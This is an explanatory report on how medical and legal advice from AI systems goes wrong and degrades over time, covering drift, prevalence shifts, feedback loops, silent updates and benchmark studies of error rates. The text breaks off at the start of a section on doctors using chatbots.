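# Wrong medical and legal advice from AI systems: the safety risks, how advice degrades over time, and how degradation is detected

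## AI advice in medicine and law, and what it means for it to degrade

An AI advice system is any AI system that advises someone on what to do about a medical or legal matter. The advice may be a number on a nurse's screen, a paragraph from a chatbot, or a list of statutes with a summary. Patients, doctors, lawyers and people without a lawyer all use such systems, and a wrong answer can harm someone's health or lose them money, rights or liberty. Some answers are wrong from the day the system comes into use, while others are right when somebody tests the system but become wrong later because the patients, the medical guidelines, the law or the system itself has changed. Degradation is a fall over time in how often a system's advice is right, or in how safe it is.

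### Three kinds of advice system

Hospitals have used software to predict patients' risks for decades, and most patients never see it. A risk model uses data from a patient's electronic health record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to calculate a score for the chance of an event such as readmission or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the score passes a set threshold, the software alerts the staff. One such model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins, flags possible sepsis in 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its advice is limited to which patients need attention now, and it goes to a professional who is free to disagree.

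General chatbots cover far more ground with far less supervision. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. It accepts whatever people type, so the same product answers questions about a rash, a lab report and an eviction notice. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also let US users connect their medical records, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

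Professional tools add retrieval. The system first searches a collection of documents, and the language model then writes its answer from the results instead of from memory alone. OpenEvidence does this with medical evidence for clinicians. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a legal counterpart, the Statutory Research Assistant. It splits a statutory code into single provisions, shortlists them with a keyword filter, and uses a language model to pick the ones relevant to the question. When the law changes, the operators can swap in the new text without retraining the model.

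These distinctions are now less clear. General chatbots can search the web too, and many people now get AI advice without choosing to. According to Stanford HAI, 84% to 92% of health-related Google searches return an AI-written summary, depending on the type of question.

### Who uses them

In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US government brief, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive models inside their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Such models were much more common in hospitals that belonged to a larger system (86%) than in independent ones (37%). Four in five hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their record software, so the people who rely on a model often can't change it themselves.

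In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding doctors used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The Association's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Much of this use is paperwork. The use closest to advice, summarizing research and standards of care, rose from 13% to 39% in two years, while 17% of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis.

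*OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, summarises a study in the medical journal JAMA of the questions US clinicians ask OpenEvidence. Between January 2024 and June 2026, clinicians asked it 271 million questions, and its monthly users grew from 355 to more than 703,000. A third of the questions concerned treatment and only 14% diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where doctors are least able to spot a bad answer. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure whether the answers were right.

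Estimates of how many lawyers use AI vary with the question asked. In the survey for Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 41% of respondents in law firms and 47% in corporate legal departments said their organisation used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or other content. Thomson Reuters reports elsewhere that the 2025 figures were 28% and 23%. Surveys of individual use give higher figures. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten of more than 1,300 legal professionals surveyed in autumn 2025 used generative AI for work. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its figure on more than 700 respondents. Part of the difference is probably due to lawyers using tools that their firm has not adopted. All these figures come from companies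 that sell products to lawyers, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the exact level of use. Legal research was the most common use among legal professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey, at 80%, and it is the task where an outdated rule does the most damage.

In a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a later KFF poll (2026), 29% said they did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. According to OpenAI, more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health each week. Legal use is less well documented. The best figure is British and comes from *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* by JUSTICE, a law reform organisation. JUSTICE and its academic partners surveyed 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26. Of the 1,428 who had had a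 legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot for help with it, rising to 26% among those aged 18 to 24.

### Errors, dates and drift

Bad advice can contain an error of commission, which is recommending something harmful or false, or an error of omission, which is leaving out something the person needed. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical test built around this distinction. The test uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. Specialists rated whether each of the possible actions listed for a case would do more good than harm. Prescribing a high-risk drug to a patient who should not have it is an error of commission, and failing to order a critical test, so that the diagnosis comes late, is an error of omission. In law, a fabricated citation (a reference to a case, statute or study that does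 not exist) is an error of commission, and failing to mention a filing deadline is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to catch. A reader can look up a drug or case name that appears in the answer, but to notice a missing test, the reader must already know that the answer should have included it.

Whether advice is right can also depend on the date. Prior and colleagues give an example from German tenancy law. A tenant receives notice on February 10, 2025, and objects by email ten days later on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid without a handwritten signature. The landlord would have been right before January 1, 2025, when an amendment to section 574b of the German Civil Code took effect. Since then, an email has been enough. A language model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model whose cutoff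 falls before the amendment may still apply the old rule. The result is stale advice, which follows a law or guideline that has since been replaced.

The newest rule is not always the right one to apply, either. In another example, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful until the rule changed on August 24 of that year, so a lawyer working on the case today needs the old rule.

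A little notation makes the remaining terms exact. Let x be a question, or a patient's data. Let f_t(x) be the system's advice at time t, y_t(x) the right answer at that time, and P_t the mix of questions that people bring. Then accuracy at time t is

A(t) = the probability that f_t(x) = y_t(x), for x drawn from P_t.

Accuracy degrades when A(t) drops below A(0), its value when the system was tested. Drift is a change in the world or the data that can cause this. Input drift is a change in the mix P_t, for instance when a hospital begins to receive older patients. Concept drift is a change in the right answer y_t, as happened for the German tenant. The system f_t can also change, sometimes through a silent update, which the supplier does not announce to users. Temporal robustness means that A(t) stays within a stated margin of A(0) as time passes and conditions change.

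An AI system's average test score can look robust while some users get bad advice. At the start of 2025, the correct answer to whether German tenants can object by email reversed. A system that still gave the old answer would have been wrong for every tenant who asked, but its score on a test covering all of German civil law would barely have changed.

### Wrong, outdated, unnoticed

The German rule helps separate three problems that people often confuse when they talk about wrong AI advice. Suppose a chatbot said in 2024 that an email would do. That advice was wrong from the start, and a better test before release could have caught it, although a change in the law happened to make it right on January 1, 2025. Now suppose the chatbot said that the tenant must sign a letter by hand. That advice was correct throughout 2024 and became wrong on January 1, even though nobody had changed the software.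 A test against the law in force at the time would have passed it, so the only protection is to test again or update the chatbot.

The third problem is that nobody notices the error. A tenant reads the outdated answer in February 2025, concludes that the emailed objection was worthless, and moves out. Nobody complains or records a mistake. This can happen whether the advice was always wrong or became wrong. A more knowledgeable model makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and it may make the remaining errors harder to see. Wu and colleagues point out that when a model is usually accurate, its users are more likely to accept its errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

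Detectability is how quickly and reliably someone can notice a fall in performance or a single wrong answer. One can be easy to notice when the other is hard. Suppose a system's advice goes from being right 95% of the time to 90%, and a reviewer checks 20 answers a month and recognises every error. The reviewer should expect one error a month before the fall and two after it. But even without a fall, two or more errors would turn up in about one month in four, so the doubled error rate is hard to tell from bad luck.

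### How errors come to light in each sector

In medicine, evidence of an error often appears late and is hard to separate from the effects of other causes. If a model flags a patient for sepsis, staff give antibiotics, and sepsis never develops, the record may not show whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. If the patient dies, the illness alone may explain the death. A missed cancer test may have no visible effect for years, and by then the hospital may have replaced the model.

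Hospitals keep a predictive model's alerts and the patients' outcomes in the same records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* reports that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluate or monitor at least some models after rollout. A chatbot's advice stays in a chat history, while the outcome, if anyone records it, goes in a clinic's files. Only 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice told KFF that they later saw a doctor or other provider about it, and the figure for mental health advice was 42%. A visit doesn't guarantee that the advice gets checked, because the doctor may never hear about the chatbot. In fact, 29% of doctors told the American Medical Association that no patient had ever disclosed using AI. Users are also a weak safeguard, since 44% of adults in KFF's later poll had little or no confidence that they could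 tell true from false health information from a chatbot.

Unlike medical advice, a court filing goes to an opponent who gains by finding mistakes and a judge who can look up every citation. Much of what they check has a definite answer, such as whether a case exists or whether a provision was in force on the relevant date. Changes in the law also have known dates, unlike changes in a hospital's patients, so someone who wants to know where a model may be out of date can list every provision amended since its cutoff and ask about those. Even so, finding the correct text for a given date can take work. Germany has no public, authoritative and machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues had to build their test from a private website.

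Most legal advice, though, never comes before a judge. The conversations that JUSTICE collected include complaint letters, refund requests, questions about tenancy deposits and a request for a script for a phone call to a bailiff. If such advice is wrong, the likely result is that someone wrongly drops a claim or pays a bill. Chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help on average, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone, which gives them some protection. But they were less likely than other people with a dispute to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). It is unknown how many errors the other sources caught, because the researchers have not yet studied the quality of the chatbots' replies or what people did with them.

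### What each kind of evidence can answer

Because errors come to light so unevenly, no single kind of evidence is enough to establish how common or how serious degradation is. Theory shows which changes can make a once-accurate system fail and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions arise.

Controlled tests put questions with known answers to a system and count the errors. When they are repeated over time, or built around a change in the law as in the tenancy case, they can isolate the effect of that change, which few other methods can do. But the tests are often unrealistic. Stanford HAI cites a January 2026 review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. The tests can also miss the topics people ask about. According to *OpenEvidence*, most published evaluations concern diagnosis and licensing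 exams, while doctors on that platform ask more than twice as often about treatment.

Observing deployed systems can show whether performance fell in a particular hospital, with its own patients and staff, which tests cannot. But the effects of illness, treatment and advice are hard to separate, which is also why a single sepsis alert is so hard to judge.

Case reports and court records document individual errors that reached people, and often show how others failed to catch them. They can't establish an error rate, because nobody counts the advice that went unchallenged. They also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove, such as a fabricated citation in a filing, which a judge can describe in a written decision. They miss cases such as a tenant who moves out after reading an outdated answer.

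## How advice that was right becomes wrong

The German tenant got a wrong answer because the law had changed. A hospital alarm can become unreliable even when neither the rules nor the software has changed. The same probability theory describes both cases and shows which changes an operator can notice.

### Inputs and right answers

Let x again stand for a question or a patient's data, and y for the right answer. In law, the facts and the date usually settle y: an objection is valid or it isn't. In medicine, two patients with identical records can fare differently, so the theory works with probabilities. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and right answer, and it is the product of two factors:

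P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes the mix of inputs, and P(y|x) is the probability that answer y is right for input x. Input drift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls input drift "virtual drift" and concept drift "real drift". It uses "mixture drift" when P(x) and P(y|x) change together.

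Input drift lowers accuracy by increasing the share of cases that the system handles badly. Suppose a model's advice is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones. If 70% of patients are under 65, it is right 90.5% of the time overall. If that share falls to 40%, overall accuracy drops to 86%, even though accuracy within each age group hasn't changed. The shift would not have affected the overall accuracy of a model that was equally accurate for both age groups. A test that reported results by age would have revealed the weakness before the drift began.

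Concept drift can make even a flawless system wrong, and it is harder to detect. Tan and colleagues point out that without the right answers, one can detect only drift that involves the inputs. If P(x) stays the same after a change, so does the distribution of everything an unchanged system calculates from x, including its answers and its stated confidence. An alarm based on those would go off as often before the change as after it. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, proves that when only P(y|x) changes, no statistic built from a fixed predictor of the model's errors detects the change better than chance.

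In practice the inputs often change too. More tenants may ask about a rule when the news covers it, and that increase could be detectable. But it would show only that the questions had changed, not which answers were now wrong. A measured fall in accuracy doesn't show what caused it either. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. The group warns that input drift and changes in how common a disease is can produce the same fall as concept drift.

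The changes that make advice wrong also differ in speed. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes abrupt drift from smooth change and from drift that recurs, for example with the seasons. An amended statute usually takes effect overnight, while the average age of a hospital's patients may rise over a decade.

### When a disease becomes rarer

The joint distribution also splits the other way:

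P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y)

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. If y is whether a patient is ill and x is the patient's data, this means the disease becomes more or less common, but ill patients' data look the same as before. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the disease must cause the data, as when a tumour leaves a mark on a scan.

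The table shows how a hypothetical alarm performs among 1,000 patients when prevalence falls from 10% to 2%. The alarm goes off for 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity).

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
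| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The general formula, with π for prevalence, is

share of true alarms = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Nearly half of the alarms used to be for sick patients. Now only one in seven is, and a nurse may reasonably start to ignore them. Yet overall accuracy has risen slightly, because the model classifies healthy patients more accurately than sick ones and there are now more healthy patients. An operator who tracked only accuracy would conclude that nothing was wrong. If prevalence rose from 2% to 10% instead, a larger share of alarms would be correct, but the model would miss five times as many sick patients.

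*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) shows the same arithmetic in real data from a contest to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. The organisers set each model to catch 90% of these changes. On the full test set, where about one image in eight showed such a change, 32% of the winning model's alarms were true. When the organisers resampled the images to a more realistic ratio of one to a hundred, only 3.5% were true. Both results fit a model that raises an alarm on roughly 27% of images without such a change, so almost the whole drop comes from the lower prevalence.

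Prevalence also affects calibration, which is how closely a system's predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. In a hospital where 20% do, it will tend to underestimate risk. The AUC, the usual measure of a risk model, can stay the same when this happens. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on P(x|y), which label shift does not change. In a simulation in *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026), prevalence shifts gradually over a year and the AUC stays near 0.83 throughout, while the average gap between predicted and true risk grows from 0.02 to 0.12.

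### Measurement and coding

An AI system relies on recorded data about a patient, which can change even when the patient's condition doesn't. Rotalinti and colleagues mention eye tests that use a light box whose bulb dims over the years, shifting the measurements for reasons unrelated to the patients' eyes. They also cite a breast-screening study in which a software update to the scanner altered the images. Recall rates tripled, although the AI model reading the images had not changed.

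Rotalinti and colleagues class such cases as input drift, because the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes. But the probability of an outcome given an input, P(y|x), will often change too, because once the bulb has dimmed, a reading that used to indicate poor eyesight can come from a healthy eye. The two types of drift therefore overlap more in clinical practice than their formal definitions suggest. Checking whether the hospital now treats different patients would not detect this drift, because only the equipment has changed.

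Changes in medical coding can affect the diagnoses a model is graded against as well as its inputs. Hospitals record diagnoses using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and its tenth revision, ICD-10, defines some diseases differently from ICD-9. A model trained on ICD-9 diagnoses may therefore give different results in a hospital that uses ICD-10. If the hospital grades the model against the new codes, some of the model's apparent errors will be due only to the changed definitions.

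### A new guideline or law

Sometimes experts or legislators change the right answer on purpose. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ dysfunction. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, models trained on the old definition perform erratically when tested against the new one.

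The German tenancy amendment was much smaller. As printed by the upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat (2024), it only replaces "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form) in the first sentence of section 574b(1). When this took effect on January 1, 2025, y for an emailed objection changed from "invalid" to "valid", while x and f stayed the same. The change applies only to objections on grounds of hardship, as the tenants' federation Deutscher Mieterbund (2025) notes, so a system that concluded that email is now enough for every tenancy letter could make new mistakes.

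Some amendments take effect at different times for different contracts. The same law relaxed the formal requirements for long commercial leases, but existing leases kept the old rule for another twelve months. If the parties agreed to change such a lease in the meantime, the new rule applied from the date of that agreement. During 2025, two shopkeepers could therefore ask the same question on the same day and need different answers. To answer correctly, the system had to know the current text of the statute and also know, or ask, when each lease began and whether the parties had amended it.

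A language model may still get an amended law wrong even if its knowledge cutoff is later than the amendment, because years of commentary and forum posts state the old rule and only a few months of text state the new one. Prior and colleagues cite medical research that traces outdated answers to training data saturated with older literature. Tests built around changed guidelines and laws can measure how often this happens.

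### Updates to the system

So far the system itself, f, has stayed fixed. For a hosted chatbot, f depends on at least three things that the supplier can change without telling anyone: the language model, the instructions sent with every question, and the index of documents that the system searches. A new instruction to keep answers short could cause an error of omission by removing the warning about a filing deadline. Deleting superseded statutes from the index would help the tenant, but it would also remove the rule that governs the 2017 blood sample.

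Guan and colleagues describe two side effects of changing the model itself. Tuning it for one aim, such as speed or compliance with safety rules, can make it worse at something else. Retraining it on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of things the model had learned earlier, such as how to recognise a rare condition. An average score can hide both. Suppose an update corrects 40 wrong answers on a test of 1,000 questions but makes 20 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the supplier can truthfully announce an improvement despite the new errors.

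In an early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when researchers repeated a set of radiology exam questions after several months, according to Guan and colleagues. GPT-4 is an old model, and the figure doesn't measure degradation, because chatbots can vary from one run to the next even without an update, and a changed answer may be a corrected one. Isolating the effect of an update would require asking each question several times before the update and several times after.

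Suppliers of risk models can also change the threshold that triggers an alert. Rotalinti and colleagues count this as concept drift, but the right answer for the patient stays the same. The change is in f, and the remedy is to find out what the supplier did.

### Feedback from the advice itself

A risk score is supposed to change what doctors do, and their actions change the recorded outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as a situation in which the data used to train or check a model depend on decisions that followed from its earlier predictions.

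Such a loop can make a good model look bad. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If the model gives 100 patients a 40% risk each and doctors prevent half of the expected cases by treating them early, 20 patients go into shock instead of 40, and the model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. If engineers retrain it on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will learn to rate such patients as fairly safe. The warnings may then stop, and doctors may no longer give the early treatment that prevented shock. A simulation with data from 130,000 critical care admissions suggests that the effect can be large. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% specificity after retraining (HealthDay, *No Universally Effective Model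 Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, 2023).

A loop can also make a harmful model look good. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. Retrained on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient. Even if ECMO has since improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital can't learn this from its records, because none of them receive it.

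van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that the standard measures can miss this kind of harm. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that with treatment 60% of slow-tumour patients and 40% of fast-tumour patients survive six months. Without treatment, only 20% of the fast-tumour patients do. Under the new policy, survival is 60% in one group and 20% in the other. The gap has doubled, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. For every 100 patients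 with fast-growing tumours, 20 more have died.

The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Hospitals are more complicated, but one counterexample is enough to show that high accuracy after deployment doesn't prove that a model helps. van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes. An operator can't tell whether a change in accuracy is good for patients without knowing whom doctors treated before, whom they treat now, and what the treatment does.

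### Estimating the harm

How much damage does degradation do? A rough estimate multiplies five quantities:

extra harm ≈ N × Δe × u × s × T

N is the number of pieces of advice the system gives per week, Δe is the rise in the error rate, u is the share of errors that users act on, s is the average harm across all errors if each were acted on, and T is the number of weeks until detection. Suppose a legal chatbot answers 10,000 questions a week and its error rate rises by one percentage point, adding 100 wrong answers a week. If users act on a fifth of them and lose $500 each time, the weekly cost is $10,000. If nobody notices for 26 weeks, the total is $260,000.

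The formula assumes that the error rate jumps once and then stays level, that the operator fixes the problem as soon as somebody detects it, and that users are no more likely to act on serious errors than on trivial ones. If they are more likely to act on serious errors, multiplying the averages underestimates the harm. An average can also hide a very large loss. If 99 errors cost $100 each and one costs $100,000, the average is about $1,100. Chakraborty therefore proposes also tracking the expected harm among the worst 5% of failures. This is especially important for stale advice, because one outdated rule produces the same mistake for everyone who asks about it, and a mistake that makes someone lose their home is far worse than the average chatbot error.

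Because the formula is a product, halving the time to detection reduces harm as much as halving the rise in errors. Faster detection matters even more if the error rate rises steadily instead of jumping. The weekly harm then grows in proportion to the time elapsed, so the total harm grows with the square of T, and halving T cuts it to a quarter.

A small rise in the error rate can do more total harm than a large one because it takes longer to detect. Suppose the only safeguard is a reviewer who checks a fixed number of randomly chosen answers each week. The number of checks needed to tell a real rise from chance grows roughly with 1/Δe², where Δe is the size of the rise. A rise of one percentage point therefore takes about 100 times as long to detect as a rise of ten points. It does a tenth of the harm per week, but about ten times as much by the time the reviewer notices. In practice, a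 complaint or the next update might end it sooner.

Accuracy can also make errors harder to detect, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right, and this automation bias can raise u and lengthen T. If users act on 20% of a mediocre chatbot's errors and 50% of an excellent one's, the same rise in the error rate does two and a half times as much harm per week with the excellent one.

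The minimum T depends on when the right answers become available. A hospital that predicts deaths within a year has to wait a year for the first complete set of outcomes, and even then treatment may have distorted them. The wording of the tenancy amendment was public before it took effect, so anyone running a legal chatbot could have asked it the question about the emailed objection on January 1, 2025, and found the error that day.

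## Experiments at a single date: how often advice is wrong and whether users notice

Controlled experiments on particular models at a particular date can measure how often the models' advice is wrong and how many of the errors people act on. The two figures usually come from different experiments, because tests that put questions directly to a model don't involve users.

### A medical test built from real consultations

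The 100 cases in NOHARM, the test by Wu and colleagues, come from 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and altered details such as exact ages and lab values so that nobody could trace the patients. Eight language models generated good and bad actions for each case, and merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings.

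The ratings run from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out of a plan is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Actions rated in between could go either way. Errors are worse the further the rating is from 5, with 3 and 7 mild, 2 and 8 moderate, and 1 and 9 severe. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way.

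In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5's plan was to cancel the dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan was to go ahead with a slower infusion, give her drugs beforehand to dampen the reaction, and warn her that a second reaction could be worse. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's plan as the stronger answer.

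The main measure is the share of cases in which a system's plan contains at least one severe error. In the newest version of the paper, this ranges from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, and omissions make up more than 80% of severe errors. In an earlier version from 2026, the maximum was 22.6% across 28 models. The increase isn't evidence that models got worse, because the two figures come from different versions of the study.

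Wu and colleagues also scored a plan to do nothing and found it potentially more harmful than any of the models. According to AMBOSS, the company whose clinical tool had the 2.9% rate, doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, no single step was important enough for its omission to count as severe. The worst system's rate of 24.6% was therefore only a third lower than the rate for doing nothing, while the best system's was 92% lower.

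Counting cases with a severe error ignores everything else in the plan, so the study's main measure is a weighted score. Severe, moderate and mild items have weights of 24, 8 and 1. Recall, R, is the weight of the appropriate actions that the plan includes, divided by the weight of all appropriate actions for the case. Precision, P, is the weight of the appropriate actions in the plan, divided by the weight of all the plan's actions that match the list. The score, called F1, combines them:

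F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, one at each level of severity, with weights that total 33. A plan that contains only the most important action has a recall of 24/33. If it recommends nothing inappropriate, its precision is 1 and its F1 is 84%. A plan with only the other two actions has a recall of 9/33 and an F1 of 43%, even though it includes more of the appropriate actions.

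A language model does the grading. Its agreement with doctors was 0.80, about the same as the doctors' agreement with each other (0.78), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the model is strict, and often records an omission when a plan implies a step without stating it. Many omissions also concern counselling and follow-up, which a chatbot or a doctor might not see as part of the question. The error rates are therefore most relevant to a reader who treats the plan as complete, and they don't measure how often patients come to harm.

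### How far the result depends on the test

Scores also depend on how researchers present the question. Wu and colleagues had specialists pick ten small changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The models' plans still got worse, and the decline was proportionally larger for weaker models. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered exam questions without changing the clinical reasoning needed to answer them. The accuracy of leading systems fell, in some cases by more than a third. Models also did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged.

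A few added words can also improve results. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led study of 20 models in which potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% when researchers added brief safety reminders. All but one of the models improved. The drop shows that a supplier could raise or lower a product's error rate by several points by editing the hidden instructions sent with every question, without changing the model. Because the study used prepared clinical instructions, it can't tell us how many bad decisions the reminders would prevent in a hospital.

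Better-known benchmarks are a poor guide to which leading model is safest. In the earlier 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues compared severe error rates with scores on tests of medical knowledge and general intelligence. A typical benchmark accounted for 53% of the variation in severe error rates across all models, but only 9% among the better half. A hospital can use exam scores to rule out a weak model, but they are little help in predicting which of two strong models will omit fewer critical steps.

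Studies disagree on whether specialised medical tools are safer than general models. In the newest version of NOHARM, retrieval-based clinical tools outperformed the best general models and were less affected by small changes to the cases. Wu and colleagues cite a comparison on public medical benchmarks in which general models did better. Both results may be right, because large models already have the knowledge that exam questions test, but a good management plan has to be complete. General models did their best on NOHARM only when the prompt asked for a complete plan, an instruction the clinical tools didn't need.

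### Legal research tools

In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal publishers' claim that retrieval prevents made-up answers, using more than 200 questions about US law (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or if it cited a source that did not support what it said. The commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

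Retrieval therefore helped, but it could not stop a model from misreading a real case or accepting a false premise. One question was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, when she had in fact joined the majority. A Thomson Reuters tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed would have missed these errors.

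These rates are out of date because the publishers have changed their products and the underlying models have improved. The researchers also designed some of the questions to provoke errors, so the rates may have been lower in everyday use even then. A later comparison is much more favourable. For its 2025 report on legal research, the testing company Vals AI put about 200 questions to three specialist tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. All four AI products outscored the lawyers overall. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist tools, although they cited better sources.

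The two studies do not establish a trend, because they used different questions and marking, and the Vals comparison did not include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that Magesh and colleagues had tested. Finding out whether those products improved would require repeating the original questions and marking the answers the same way. The comparison with lawyers is still useful because it shows that the alternative to an AI answer is often a human answer that also contains mistakes.

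### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Researchers testing a system alone give it all the information it needs, whereas patients have to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could arise at home, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use. Most of the last group, which served as the control, relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

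When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users but was better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success.

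Part of the loss came from what users told the models. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, 16 opened with incomplete information, though in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

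Users also failed to list any relevant condition in about half of the conversations in which the chatbot named one, even assuming that every correct final answer came from the chatbot. Picking the right suggestion was hard, because the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of them were correct. The users' final lists were slightly more accurate, with 39% of the conditions correct.

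The participants were paid £2.25 to play a part. Someone with real symptoms might ask more questions and read the replies more carefully, or might panic and do neither. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users. On some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while its users scored below 20%. When another language model played the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the participants had, and its results on individual scenarios did not predict which conditions people would miss.

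### Doctors with a chatbot

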